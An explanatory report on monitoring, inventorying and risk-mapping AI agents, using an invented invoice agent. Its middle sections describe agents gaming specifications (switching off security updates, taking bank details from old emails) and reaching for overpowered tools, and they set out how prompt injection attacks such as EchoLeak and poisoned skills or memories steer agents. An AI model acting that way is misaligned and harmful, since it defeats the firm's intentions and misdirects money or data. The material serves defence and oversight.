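# Monitoring, auditing and risk-mapping AI agents in critical business processes

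## AI agents in business processes and the security teams that watch them

An AI agent is a system built on a language model that pursues a goal by choosing and carrying out actions through software tools. A chatbot can draft a letter to a supplier, but an agent can also send it, look up what the firm owes and release the payment. Organisations that let agents do such work need to know what the agents are doing, what they could damage and when to stop them. Monitoring means watching agents as they work or soon afterwards. Before that, the organisation maps the risks by working out which money, records and people each agent could harm. In a later audit, someone who does not run the agent checks whether the agent and the controls around it work as their owners claim. Much of the vocabulary for these activities comes from computer security, where specialist teams have long watched networks for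 intruders.

### How an agent works through a case

The language model inside an agent only produces text. Ordinary software around it sends the model instructions, the material to work on and a list of available tools, then reads the reply. If the reply contains a tool request, the software carries it out and sends the result back to the model. Each exchange with the model is a model call, and each request to other software, such as reading a record or sending a payment, is a tool call. The loop runs until a reply contains no tool request or the software reaches a set limit.

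The running example is an invented firm whose invoice agent handles 2,000 supplier invoices a day. The invoices average €4,000, so about €8 million a day passes through the agent. It can approve payments and change suppliers' bank details. Each invoice is one case, meaning one unit of business work.

Suppose an invoice for €4,000 arrives by email from a packaging supplier. The first model call contains the firm's standing instructions, the text of the invoice and the list of tools. The reply contains a request for the supplier's record, and the software fetches it. The second call also includes that record, and its reply contains a request for the purchase order. The third reply contains a request for the delivery note. The quantities and prices match, but the invoice gives a different bank account from the one on file, with a note that the supplier has changed banks. The next reply contains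 a request to update the account, and the one after that contains a request to approve the payment.

The first three of these five tool calls only read data. The fourth determines where this and every later payment to the supplier will go, and the fifth sends money. The trace is the ordered record of every input, model call, tool call and result in the run.

Talos, Cisco's threat-research group, points out that language models are not deterministic, so an agent may take different steps each time it completes the same task. The invoice agent may update the account in one run and pass the same invoice to a clerk in another. Testing before launch is therefore less conclusive than for a conventional payment program, whose branches a tester can check one by one.

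A business process is critical when a failure in it costs serious money, harms customers or staff, breaks the law or halts other work, and above all when the firm cannot easily undo the result. Paying suppliers is one such process. An error in one invoice in a thousand would affect two of the invented firm's invoices a day, worth about €8,000, which the firm could probably absorb. But a single wrong account number in a large supplier's record could misdirect payments for weeks.

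*Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, written by the Australian Signals Directorate with cyber security agencies in the United States, Britain, Canada and New Zealand, advises organisations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks and never to grant them broad or unrestricted access. Under that advice, the invented firm should not have its agent in this form.

### How far agents have moved into consequential work

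Even so, large companies are deploying agents quickly. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 1,719 people by the consultancy McKinsey in May and June 2026. Among respondents at organisations with annual revenue above $1 billion, 40% said their employer was scaling agents in at least one business function, up from 27% a year earlier. At smaller organisations the share stayed at 22%. The survey defined agents much as above, as systems that plan and execute several steps of a workflow on their own.

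"Scaling" is the respondents' own description, and an agent that sorts IT tickets counts the same as one that releases payments. The shares are lower for individual functions. According to IDM's *Agent Use Follows Industry Value, Not Hype*, a trade-press account of the same survey, 12% of all respondents reported scaling agents in IT, 11% in knowledge management and 10% in software engineering, with manufacturing last at 3%. So a large company that is "scaling agents" may well be doing so in only one or two departments, often technical ones.

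A second figure seems more directly relevant to consequential work. Srikumar and Nguyen (2026), in *We Can’t Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here’s What It Will Take*, write that "action" tools, which agents use to change files, run programs or move money, rose from 27% of the tools agents used in November 2024 to 65% by February 2026. The figure comes from a UK AI Security Institute study, *How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026), but Stein counted something narrower than that summary suggests.

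Stein collected 177,436 publicly available tools for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting agents to other software. Developers publish these tools in packages called MCP servers. A language model sorted the tools into three classes: perception tools read data, reasoning tools analyse it, and action tools change something outside the agent, for instance by editing a file or transferring money. Human raters who checked samples agreed with the model's classification 81% of the time.

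The 27% and the 65% are shares of downloads. By count, action tools made up only 36% of the collection. Stein estimated use from monthly downloads on the public package registries npm and PyPI, which covered 3,854 of the 19,388 servers, and treated one installation of a server as one use of every tool on it. A popular server with many action tools therefore raises the share, even if nobody calls most of those tools. The rise came mainly from general-purpose tools that let an agent operate a web browser or a whole computer. Among servers published by registered companies, the share rose more, from 21% to 71%.

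Stein cautions that the data may mostly show what developers are trying out rather than what runs in routine production. Servers for software and IT work took 90% of downloads, while those for business management, finance and customer service took 5%. The data also exclude private tools, so an invoice agent connected to a firm's own accounting system would not appear. The figure is good evidence that developers now equip agents to act, but weak evidence of how many payments or customer records agents handle today. Stein's count of public servers with tools that can execute payments is more informative about money. It rose from 47 in January 2025 to 1,578 in February 2026, though it does not measure how much money moves through those servers.

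### Four sources of harm

The fourth tool call in the invoice run changed the bank account in the supplier's record. If the firm later finds that it has paid the wrong party, at least four different sequences of events could have produced that same entry.

An outsider may have manipulated the agent. The usual method is prompt injection, which places text in the agent's input that makes it follow an attacker's instructions. The attacker can type the text to the agent directly or, in the indirect form, hide it in an email, web page or document that the agent will read. Prompt injection works because a language model receives its instructions and its working material together as text, and treats any of it as a possible instruction. Free-form language also has no fixed format that a filter could enforce.

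The best-known demonstration is EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant that answers employees' questions from their email and files. Reddy and Gujral (2025) reconstruct how it worked in *EchoLeak*. An attacker sent an employee an email that read like normal business correspondence but contained instructions for the assistant. When the employee later asked Copilot about something else, Copilot retrieved the email as background and followed the instructions, putting confidential details in the web address of an image in its answer. The employee's software loaded the image automatically, which sent the details to the attacker without the employee having to click on anything.

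Researchers at Aim Security built the attack and reported it to Microsoft in January 2025. Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers in May, and public disclosure followed on 11 June as CVE-2025-32711. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), an entry in the vulnerability list of Spain's cybersecurity institute, rates the flaw's severity at 9.3 out of 10. Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak a real-world exploit, which is fair in that it worked against a widely used product, but Microsoft found no evidence that anyone had used it against a victim. Copilot could not send an email on its own, so the attack had to smuggle the data out through a picture. The invented invoice agent reads documents from outsiders all day and can do more than Copilot could, since it already has the power to redirect payments.

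The second possibility is that someone inside the firm misused the agent. A clerk who is not allowed to edit supplier records might ask the agent, which is allowed, to do it. The Australian Signals Directorate describes a similar case in which an insider asks an agent that installs software updates to apply a security patch and "clean up" the firewall logs. The agent has permission to delete the logs, and nothing checks whether the insider belongs to the group that may order the deletion, so the agent deletes evidence during routine maintenance.

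The agent may also have made a mistake, without anyone intending harm. Language models sometimes misread documents or produce plausible but false statements, called hallucinations. The invoice agent might copy one digit wrongly, or write a new account number into the record of another supplier with a similar name. Stein cites agents in live use whose errors deleted databases and exposed hundreds of thousands of patient records, and notes that they could do this damage because they had tools for irreversible actions.

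The last source is the hardest to describe, because the agent may get its facts right and even finish its task, but go about it the wrong way. An agent told to keep a server running as much as possible might switch off security updates because they require restarts. The Australian Signals Directorate uses this example to illustrate what researchers call specification gaming, where a system meets its goal as written but defeats the goal's purpose. In the invoice case, suppose the bank returns a payment because the supplier has closed its account. The agent searches old correspondence, finds another account number and enters it. The money might even arrive, and a count of completed invoices would show no problem. But no one at the firm approved taking bank details from old emails, and the next number found this way might belong to somebody else.

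These categories partly overlap. An injected instruction succeeds partly because the model mistakenly treats an email as an order, and a vague request from an honest employee can look much like a malicious one. The distinctions are still useful because the remedies differ. After an outside attack, the firm has to search for other messages from the same sender. After misuse by an insider, it has to deal with that person's access, and after a mistake, it has to find the other records affected by the same error. If an agent took an unapproved route, the fault may lie in the goal the firm wrote.

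### What a security operations centre does

Larger organisations already have people who look for attackers and dishonest insiders. A security operations centre (SOC) is the team that collects security records, investigates alerts and responds to incidents. According to Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), analysts in a typical SOC sort through events and alerts, while engineers maintain the tools and connect new systems. Some teams also have specialists who study attackers.

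The work starts with collecting records of who logged in to which machine, which programs ran and what traffic crossed the network. The main tool is security information and event management (SIEM) software, in which the SOC gathers records from many systems and runs its detection rules. Coverage matters as much as volume. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Implementing SIEM and SOAR platforms* (2025) gives the example of an organisation that connects only ten of its twelve directory servers, which manage users' accounts and rights, to its SIEM and so cannot see what happens on the other two.

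The next step is detection. A rule might raise an alert when one account fails to log in fifty times in a minute. Other attacks break no obvious rule, because the intruder has stolen a valid password and behaves like an employee. A SOC can look for these attacks with behaviour analytics, also called user and entity behaviour analytics (UEBA). IEEE's *User Behavior Analytics* explains that this software builds a baseline, a statistical description of normal activity, for each user, device or application and compares new activity against it. A payroll clerk who starts downloading engineering drawings at night would score as highly unusual.

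An alert is only a suspicion, so an analyst has to triage it by deciding whether it is real, how urgent it is and who should handle it. Many alerts are false positives, raised when nothing is wrong. The Australian Signals Directorate warns in its SIEM guidance that a team facing too many of them may develop "alert fatigue" and miss a real incident or respond to it late. It adds that this imbalance is more common than the opposite one, because security teams tend to collect too much data.

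If the team confirms the alert, it may disconnect a machine from the network, revoke a password or block traffic, then work out what happened and restore what the incident damaged. Software can automate some of these steps by following a prepared plan, but this can lock out legitimate users when their normal work triggers the plan.

Speed matters a great deal when security teams suspect an agent. Srikumar and Nguyen report that in March 2026 an internal agent at Meta exposed sensitive user and company data for two hours before anyone caught it. If the invented firm's invoices arrive evenly around the clock, its agent handles about 167 invoices in two hours, worth about €670,000.

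Speed depends on recognising that something is wrong, and the SOC often needs the business's help to do that. *11 Strategies of a World-Class Cybersecurity Operations Center* (2022), a handbook from MITRE, an American not-for-profit research organisation, lists knowing "what you are protecting and why" as its first strategy. A SOC analyst who looks into the changed bank account will find a valid agent using a valid permission on an ordinary working day. The analyst cannot tell from login records whether the packaging supplier has really changed banks, but the process owner, the manager responsible for supplier payments and their results, can have someone phone the supplier and ask.

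## Making an inventory of agents, owners and permissions

An inventory should name a contact for every agent and record what the agent can do and how to stop it. An analyst who finds a changed bank account, for example, can phone the process owner only if someone has written down who that is. In IT Brew's *7 tried-and-true controls for agentic AI*, Ben Beath, chief AI officer at the IT services firm Avanade, describes an internal rule that no agent goes live without a named person to contact if it breaks. He adds that, surprisingly often, nobody can say who that person is.

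### Finding the agents

Agents leave different evidence depending on how someone set them up: a contract, an account, a grant of access, network traffic or an installed program. No single search covers all of these, so an organisation has to run several and merge the results.

The easiest places to start are purchasing records and the registers of agent-building platforms. Microsoft, for instance, is merging its registers into Agent 365, its product for managing a company's agents. WWT's *Microsoft Agent 365 now generally available expands capabilities and integrations*, a repost of Microsoft's announcement, describes a preview feature that also imports agents from Amazon Bedrock and Google Cloud. But a register covers only the platforms connected to it. If a developer writes an agent as a script and pays for model access with a company card, the agent doesn't appear in any register, and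 the purchasing record shows only a software subscription.

Agents inside purchased software are harder to find this way. A firm may not know that a supplier added an agent to its accounting package in a later update. Security products can miss these agents too. Scalzi (2026), in *Security Monitoring of AI Agents in Microsoft Defender XDR*, notes that Defender cannot monitor Microsoft 365 Copilot or Security Copilot, because Microsoft runs these assistants itself. Their activity goes to a separate audit product. For most purchased software, the firm has to ask the supplier which functions act on their own, which accounts they use and whether a customer can switch them off. It should ask again after each major update.

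The next place to look is the identity directory, which holds the accounts of people and programs and controls what they can sign in to. In Microsoft's directory, Entra, a feature called Microsoft Entra Agent ID gives agents their own type of account, and administrators can list the agents that have one. The list omits agents that use an employee's account or an ordinary application account, as many older agents do. According to *Microsoft Entra Agent ID* by EntraDiff, which tracks changes to Microsoft's documentation, Microsoft only began moving existing agents built in Copilot Studio, its low-code tool for building agents, to the new accounts in August 2026.

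Directories also record the permissions employees grant when they click "allow" to let an outside application read email or files, usually under a standard called OAuth. A review of these grants can reveal outside services that the purchasing department doesn't know about, but not which of them contain an agent, since a calendar tool and an agent may have the same permission. It also misses agents that were given a password or an API key, a fixed string that gives access to anyone who has it. NIST's *Back to the Future*, a post by two identity specialists at the American standards institute, describes giving agents personal passwords as common, and long-lived keys as often the fastest way to get an agent working.

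Network traffic can expose agents that have no account of their own. Microsoft offers a preview tool that inspects internet traffic and links each agent it detects to a user, a device and a program. It labels agents registered with Entra Agent ID as "managed" and the rest as "shadow" agents, meaning agents that the organisation has not approved. For agents on staff computers, the tool works only if the computer runs Microsoft's network client and the company decrypts the traffic for inspection. It therefore misses agents on employees' private laptops, agents in a supplier's data centre, and agents that use a model on the same machine and never contact the internet. Another Microsoft feature looks for unauthorised MCP servers in the traffic, which can reveal the tools an agent uses as well as its connection to a model.

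The last search covers software on staff computers, including browser extensions. It can find the laptop agent with its own local model, but it misses agents that run on a website, and an agent written as a short script looks much like any other script. Specialised detection still covers few programs. Scalzi names only four that Defender's preview protection for local agents supports, all of them for coding.

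Staff who set up agents without approval may not think they have done anything unusual. EntraDiff reports that one Entra setting allows any user in an organisation to create the template from which agents get their accounts. Asking each department what it uses, with a promise that nobody will be punished for answering, is probably worthwhile because a clerk can describe an agent on a private laptop that the technical searches would miss.

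The same agent may turn up in several searches under different names. Display names can change, so whoever merges the lists should match agents by their permanent directory identifiers where these exist. The invented firm's invoice agent would appear in the platform register and the directory, but not in a search of staff computers, because it runs on a server.

### What an inventory entry contains

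An entry has to be useful to an analyst who is looking at an alert at three in the morning and has never heard of the agent. Below is an example for the invoice agent, with all details invented.

| Field | Entry for the invoice agent |
|---|---|
| Identifier | Permanent directory identifier, plus the current display name |
| Owner | Head of accounts payable, who answers for the results; a named finance-systems engineer, who runs the agent |
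| Purpose | Match supplier invoices to orders and deliveries and approve payment; 2,000 invoices a day averaging €4,000 |
| Model and version | An outside provider's language model, fixed at the version the firm tested on 1 September 2026 |
| Tools | Read supplier record, purchase order and delivery note; change bank details; approve payment |
| Data | Invoices, orders, delivery notes, suppliers' contacts and bank details |
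| Permissions | Read access to all the data above; write access to every supplier's bank details; payment approval |
| Who may instruct it | Accounts payable clerks; suppliers may send invoices but not instructions |
| Agents that rely on it | A cash-forecasting agent that reads the approved payments each evening |
| How to switch it off | Disable its directory identity and remove its rights in the accounting system; clerks then take over the queue |
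| Last review | 1 October 2026, by the head of accounts payable |

The owner field names two people because the person who understands the process often cannot operate the software. Microsoft similarly separates owners, who handle setup and credentials, from sponsors, who represent the business and decide whether to keep the agent. Digital NSW's *AI agent usage and deployment guidance* (2025), which is voluntary for New South Wales government agencies, recommends a primary owner, typically from the business, and a second from IT when an agent spans both. It also suggests a default limit of three to five agents per owner. It gives no evidence for that limit, but a manager who owns forty agents is unlikely to know what most of them do.

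In Entra, a list of permissions copied only from an agent's own directory entry may be incomplete. Every agent identity comes from a blueprint, a template that holds the credentials and can pass permissions to all the agents created from it. Compass Security's *Entra Agent ID from a Security Perspective* (2026) reports tests in which these inherited permissions did not appear on the agent's own entry. To find them, an administrator has to check which permissions the blueprint allows agents to inherit, and then which of those the organisation has granted.

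The person filling in the field also cannot assume that the platform has already blocked dangerous permissions. Compass Security tried to assign 1,041 permissions to agent identities, and Entra blocked 97 of them. One of the 944 it allowed lets an agent add credentials to other applications, even though Entra blocks a closely related permission with much the same effect.

The "Who may instruct it" field should list both the people authorised to instruct the agent and the channels through which outsiders' text reaches it, because an outsider can use prompt injection to bypass the rule on who may give instructions.

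The instructions for switching the agent off need similar care. Microsoft lets administrators disable a single agent identity or a whole blueprint, and also offers access policies that block agents from signing in. But EntraDiff notes that a policy aimed at an agent identity does not cover work the agent does for a signed-in user, because the policy check then applies to the user. An analyst who relied on such a policy could believe the agent had stopped while clerks were still sending it requests. Disabling the blueprint also stops every other agent built from it. For the invoice agent, the entry should also state the effect of stopping it, which is that clerks would have 2,000 more invoices to handle each day.

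### Three ways to give an agent an identity

Suppose a clerk called Anna asks the invoice agent to correct the packaging supplier's bank details. The account the agent uses largely determines what an investigator later finds in the accounting system's log.

| Account the agent uses | What the log shows | What remains unclear |
|---|---|---|
| Anna's own account | Anna changed the bank details | Whether Anna or the agent made the change |
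| A shared service account | "Finance-service" changed the bank details | Which program made the change, and who asked for it |
| A separate agent identity acting for Anna | The invoice agent changed the bank details on Anna's behalf | Whether Anna asked for this particular account number |

Using Anna's account needs no setup, but it gives the agent all of Anna's permissions, whether or not the task requires them. If the change turns out to be fraudulent, Anna can say that the agent did it, and the log cannot show whether it did. NIST warns that this undermines non-repudiation, the ability to prove who carried out an action, which matters especially for financial transactions.

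A service account belongs to software, not a person, so nobody mistakes the change for one Anna made herself. But programs that share an account usually share a key as well, and NIST points out that such keys often sit unprotected in configuration files and logs, where another person or program can pick them up. If the firm revokes the key to stop the invoice agent, it also stops every other program that uses the account.

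An agent with its own identity can act on behalf of a named user. Microsoft's *Agent OAuth flows* describes the sequence in Entra. Anna signs in to an application, which passes her token, a temporary digital pass, to the agent. If Anna has consented, the agent exchanges it for a new token to use with the target system. The new token identifies Anna as the subject and the agent as the actor, so the accounting system can record both. It can also refuse a change to supplier records if Anna herself has no right to edit them.

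This is clearly the best of the three for work that people request, but it does not suit all of the invoice agent's work. Invoices arrive by email at all hours, usually when no clerk is signed in. The agent then has to act under its own identity, and the log records only the agent. Its sponsor is accountable for it in general but did not request the individual payment. The firm could let the agent match invoices by itself but require a signed-in clerk for every change of bank details, so that a person's name is attached to the riskier action.

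Even an agent with its own identity can be hard to recognise in the records. Microsoft's documentation for its cloud service in China describes an audit-log field that marks whether an agent took part in an event. But in a list of frequently asked questions, Microsoft says that audit logs do not distinguish agents by default and that administrators should look up each account's identifier. It adds that agents appear as ordinary applications in the activity logs for Microsoft Graph, the interface through which programs reach Microsoft 365 data. Some agents also have a second account that works like an employee's, and those accounts appear as users. A firm should run a test action with its own agent and check the resulting log entry before relying on either description.

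Standards for tracking agents, their owners and their permissions are at an early stage. Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, set out a possible project for NIST's National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE). They want access systems to tell agents from humans, and organisations to link agents to specific users and each action to the agent that took it. The February draft consists largely of questions, such as which details an agent's identity must include and whether those details should change with each task. It excludes agents from untrusted outside sources.

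Galluzzo (2026) reports in *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* that the paper drew more than 600 formal responses. In mid-November 2026, NCCoE's web page for the project, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, still listed no later version, though the centre had released a summary of the comments and an online resource hub. The page now calls agents "SI agents", for "super intelligence". NIST's post takes a firmer position than the draft: each agent should have its own identifier, credentials and rights, tied to the identity of the user or system that operates it.

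### How inventories go stale

An inventory is only as current as its last check, because developers add tools, providers withdraw model versions, and owners change jobs. New agents can also appear without anyone at the firm creating them. Compass Security found that if a customer accepts a supplier's blueprint, whoever holds the blueprint's credentials can create further agent identities in the customer's directory. These can inherit permissions the customer has already granted. Microsoft allows up to 250 identities per blueprint for outside platforms that act without a signed-in user, so one approval can still add many agents.

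The most direct way to check the register is to compare it with network traffic. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the firm's register lists 40 agents and a month of network inspection finds 46, of which 34 are on the register. Twelve agents are then running without an entry. The other six registered agents produced no visible traffic, so they may be inactive or may run where the inspection does not reach.

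The two lists together contain 52 agents, and a rough calculation suggests that about two more are on neither. Inspection found 34 of the 40 registered agents, or 85%. If it finds unregistered agents at the same rate, the 46 agents it found are 85% of a total of about 54. The true number is probably higher, because an agent on a company computer is more likely both to be registered and to show up in the traffic, while agents inside purchased software may be missing from both lists.

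Long inactivity is another warning sign. EntraDiff describes a preview policy in Entra that notifies an agent's owner after 60 days of inactivity, disables the identity after 90 and deletes it after 455. The policy clears out abandoned agents, but it would also disable one that works only on the annual accounts, and the finance team might not notice until year end.

Some agents are only partly retired. *Policies for Microsoft Agent 365*, documentation from the software supplier Rencore, describes a check for agents with a disabled user account but a working agent identity. Such an agent looks retired because its mailbox is gone, but it can still obtain access and act. Conversely, when an administrator deletes an agent identity, its user account stays in the directory, although nobody can sign in with it.

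Departed owners are easy to detect by comparing the owner field with the personnel list. Microsoft can transfer sponsorship automatically when a sponsor leaves or changes roles. This keeps the field filled, but the new sponsor may know nothing about the agent. A better test is to pick a few entries each month, ask the person named what the agent does, which tools it has and how to stop it, and compare the answers with the agent's current settings. If the head of accounts payable does not know that the invoice agent can change bank details, updating the review date is not enough.

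## Mapping what each agent could damage

The inventory entry for the invoice agent lists two powerful permissions: changing suppliers' bank details and approving payments. Accounts payable has to do both jobs, so a manager who reviews the list line by line might accept each one. Together, they let an attacker redirect a supplier's money with a single email. A risk map is a way to find such combinations before attackers exploit them.

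To map what an agent could damage, the organisation draws the business process and marks the decisions the agent takes. It then draws a graph of everything the agent can access and traces how far a compromised or mistaken agent could reach. Finally, it writes up the worst paths as scenarios and ranks them.

### From the business process to a graph

The process can be drawn simply, with one box for each step between the invoice's arrival and the bank transfer, and a mark wherever the agent makes a decision instead of a person or a fixed rule. In the invented firm, the agent decides whether an invoice matches, whether to pay it or pass it to a clerk, and whether a note about a new bank account is genuine. The firm may never have meant to delegate the decision about bank accounts, but it did so when it gave the agent a tool for editing records to save clerks some typing.

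*Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (2026) offers a suitable form for the graph. Users, agents, tools and databases are nodes, and each transfer of information is an arrow. That system adds arrows while the agents run, but a risk map needs every arrow that the permissions allow, including those not yet used.

| From | To | What passes |
|---|---|---|
| Anyone who can send email | Invoice agent | Invoice text |
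| Accounts payable clerks | Invoice agent | Requests |
| Supplier records, orders, delivery notes | Invoice agent | Names, prices, bank details |
| Invoice agent | Supplier records | New bank details |
| Invoice agent | Payment system | Approvals |
| Payment system | Cash-forecasting agent | List of approved payments |

On the map, an outsider with an email address is two arrows away from the suppliers' bank details. The agent's blast radius is everything it can reach by following the arrows. *SoK: Trust-Authorization Mismatch in LLM Agent Interactions* (2025) describes a blast radius as all the resources that a user or program can access in a permission graph.

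The map should cover everything an agent's permissions allow, whether the agent is compromised or merely mistaken. A compromised agent could use any of its permissions, and tests suggest that a mistaken agent won't always keep to the tools its task requires. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) cites an experiment with 544 scenarios in which 6 of 11 agents chose an unnecessarily powerful tool more than 30% of the time. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (2026), apparently the source of those figures, reports that the most restrained models stayed below 10%, and that many agents moved to more powerful tools after repeated failures.

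Removing permissions that an agent never uses is an easy way to limit the damage it could do. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* cites a vendor's analysis which found that accounts across several cloud services used only 1% of the permissions they held.

### Reach through other agents and tools

Suppose the cash-forecasting agent can also draw on the firm's credit line. Someone who tricks the invoice agent into approving false payments could then also cause needless borrowing, even though the invoice agent has no access to the credit line. A review of each agent's own permissions would miss this risk.

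*A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (Parisel, 2026) gives a formal way to find such links. One agent can influence another if it can write something the other reads or the two can exchange messages. To decide which links deserve attention, Parisel arranges the organisation's resources in a tree and calculates the distance between any two as d = F / 2^(2D + 1). D is the depth of the smallest unit that contains both resources, with the whole organisation at depth 0, and F is a multiplier between 1 and 2 for sensitivity. Two resources in different departments are therefore between 0.5 and 1 apart, while two in separate systems of the same department are between 0.125 and 0.25 apart. When agents share a resource, the link's score is the largest distance between anything one can write and anything the other can read. The graph keeps only links whose scores reach a threshold the organisation chooses.

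With a threshold of 0.5, the graph would link the invoice agent and the cash-forecasting agent if the forecasting agent also read sales data from another department, but not if both agents stayed within finance, even though much of the possible damage lies there. Parisel says that the distance does not measure an action's severity, and that a link does not prove that data ever flows along it. The graph connects only different agents, so it would not show that the invoice agent can both change an account and pay it. The method seems best suited to a company with hundreds of agents that needs to decide which pairs to examine by hand.

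Tools can combine in the same way. *Detecting Insecure Compositions of Clean Agent Skills via Capability-Flow Graph Analysis* (Li, Fu and colleagues, 2026) reports 612 dangerous combinations among 13,598 skills that had passed a public marketplace's security review. Skills are packages of instructions and scripts that an agent loads when it needs them. In one combination, the first skill reads issues that the public has posted on a software project, and the second installs and runs projects. An attacker who posts the right text in an issue can get the agent to pass that text to the second skill and run the attacker's code.

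The study also shows how to limit false paths on the map. Li and colleagues drew an arrow between two skills only if their formats were compatible, the agent could see the output of one and control the input of the other, and the skills' files supported both claims. With one of the language models they tested, 85.6% of the resulting paths worked as attacks, compared with 16.5% to 18.2% for simpler methods.

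### Untrusted text, confidential data and a way out

In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, Willison (2025) warns against a common combination in a single agent: access to private data, exposure to text that an attacker could have written, and a way to communicate with the outside. Together, these let an attacker plant instructions in the text that make the agent send out the private data. Removing any one of the three prevents this theft. EchoLeak had all three, with a web address for an image as the outside channel.

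Checking tool calls one at a time can easily miss the danger, because reading an email, looking up a record and loading an image are all ordinary actions. McKerchar's *Inside the lethal trifecta*, written for the security vendor Sophos, says that agents that companies already use often have all three abilities.

The invoice agent cannot send email, but an attacker's instruction could make it do something worse, such as issue a payment. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) covers this case by widening the last ingredient, external communication, to include any change of state. Under the rule, an agent may have at most two of these three properties within one session: it processes untrustworthy input, it can access sensitive systems or private data, and it can change state or communicate externally. If it needs all three, a person or another reliable check has to supervise it. The invoice agent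 has all three, so under the rule it should not run unsupervised.

An agent with only two of the properties can still be unsafe. Willison objected in *New prompt injection papers* (2025) that untrusted input and the power to change things can do harm without any private data. For instance, an agent that reads strangers' messages and edits a public website could publish a scam. Meta itself says the rule does not protect against agents' mistakes or excessive permissions. Supervision also doesn't help much if people approve whatever appears on the screen. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* cites one vendor's report that users of its coding agent approved 93% of permission requests, though many of those requests may have deserved approval.

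In the invoice case, the firm could split the work so that one agent reads the invoice and fills in a form, and another makes the payment without seeing the email. Hidden instructions would then have trouble reaching the paying agent, but a false account number would still pass easily, because the form has a field for it. This fraud requires no prompt injection, and criminals sent false bank details to human clerks long before agents existed.

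### The Five Eyes categories and the procurement agent

*Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, published in May 2026 by the Australian Signals Directorate and five other cyber agencies from the Five Eyes intelligence alliance, sorts the risks into five categories. Privilege risks arise when an agent has more rights than it needs or someone steals its identity. Design and configuration risks come from poor set-up, such as a system that checks permissions only at start-up. Behaviour risks include specification gaming, deception and prompt injection. Structural risks come from the connections among agents, tools and the outside world, through which one error can spread. Accountability risks arise when nobody can work out which component or decision caused a result.

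The agencies illustrate privilege risks with an invented procurement agent. An organisation gives the agent broad access to its financial systems, email and contracts, and reviews those permissions only when the agent goes live. Over time, other agents come to trust its output. An attacker compromises a minor tool that the agent uses and inherits the agent's excessive permissions. The attacker can then alter contracts and approve payments without raising an alert. The logs look legitimate because they record a trusted agent using its own permissions, so the organisation takes longer to notice the attack.

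A list of permissions would make the tool look low-risk, since it can do very little. The graph shows the risk more accurately if it has an arrow from the tool back to the agent, because the text a tool returns can carry a prompt injection. Anyone drawing the map should therefore treat every tool, including those that only read data, as a possible entry point for an attack.

The agencies call this pattern a confused deputy, in which someone with fewer access rights than a trusted program gets the program to misuse its rights. The attacker may not have to break into anything. *Security Risks in Tool-Enabled AI Agents* (2026) describes a company agent that can read all the company's source code. Anyone who has taken over an ordinary employee's account can ask the agent for projects closed to that employee.

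The organisation can find confused deputies on the map by checking, for each arrow into the agent, whether the sender is allowed to perform the resulting action directly. The packaging supplier is allowed to send invoices but not to edit the firm's records. A new account number in its invoice is therefore only a proposal, and someone with permission to edit the records should decide whether to accept it.

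### What OWASP's list and hazard analysis add

OWASP, an open-source security community, takes a more specific approach by listing the ten most critical security risks for agentic applications (OWASP, 2025). More than 100 experts and practitioners contributed to the list. Each risk below comes with an invented example from the invoice firm and the Five Eyes category that seems closest.

| OWASP risk | Example at the invoice firm | Closest Five Eyes category |
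|---|---|---|
| Agent goal hijack | Hidden text in an invoice redirects payments | Behaviour |
| Tool misuse and exploitation | A request to "tidy old records" makes the agent overwrite valid accounts | Structural |
| Identity and privilege abuse | A clerk has the agent make a change that the clerk may not make | Privilege |
| Agentic supply chain vulnerabilities | A purchased invoice reader returns altered account numbers | Structural |
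| Unexpected code execution | None, as the agent has no tool for running programs | Structural |
| Memory and context poisoning | A false note about a supplier's bank stays in the agent's memory | Behaviour |
| Insecure inter-agent communication | Someone forges a message to the cash-forecasting agent | Structural |
| Cascading failures | False approvals distort the forecast, and the firm borrows needlessly | Structural |
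| Human-agent trust exploitation | A clerk approves a payment because the agent reports that it is safe | None |
| Rogue agents | The agent starts changing accounts with no invoice to process | Structural |

OWASP's list is better at describing how particular attacks work. *Agentic Security* (Sotiropoulos, 2026), a presentation by one of the list's leaders, gives an example of human-agent trust exploitation that the five categories would probably miss. An attacker plants a false entry in an assistant's memory, the assistant tells a finance employee that a supplier payment has passed the policy checks, and the employee approves a fraudulent payment. But the Five Eyes guidance has a category for accountability, which OWASP's ten risks lack. A firm that used only OWASP's list might block many attacks and still be unable to explain a wrong payment afterwards.

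Both lists start from common agent failures. System-theoretic process analysis (STPA), a method from safety engineering, starts from the losses an organisation wants to avoid. Analysts work back from each loss to the hazards that could lead to it, then to unsafe control actions, and finally to constraints that prevent those actions. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) explains that STPA models the whole system of controls because accidents can arise from interactions between components that are each working as designed.

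*Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (Doshi, Hong and colleagues, 2026) adapts the method to AI agents. Its example is an agent that resolves calendar conflicts and notifies the people affected. A user's appointment for treatment of a sexually transmitted disease conflicts with a work meeting. The agent correctly moves the meeting, but it also emails the user's colleagues the reason. A list of attacks would do little to help identify this risk, because it involves no attacker and no broken tool.

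Doshi and colleagues first ask who has a stake in the system, what each person values and what losses would violate those values. They then turn the important losses into rules that software outside the agent can enforce. Some rules forbid an action, such as putting private details in an email, and others require one, such as notifying every attendee after a change. Safe actions go ahead, and doubtful ones wait for a person to decide. In a mathematical model of a calendar agent, a program searched all sequences of steps up to a fixed length and found no violation once the rules were in force. This shows that the rules are consistent with one another, but the team had not yet built the software to enforce them on real agents.

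At the invoice firm, one loss is money paid to the wrong party, and the hazard is a false account number that everyone treats as genuine. One constraint is that before anyone pays a new account, a clerk must phone the supplier on a number that was on file before the invoice arrived. If the clerk dials the number printed on the invoice instead, the attacker answers and confirms the change, even though the agent, the clerk and the approval record have all worked as designed. STPA also covers an agent's failure to act. For example, if the agent doesn't record a confirmed change, the supplier goes unpaid.

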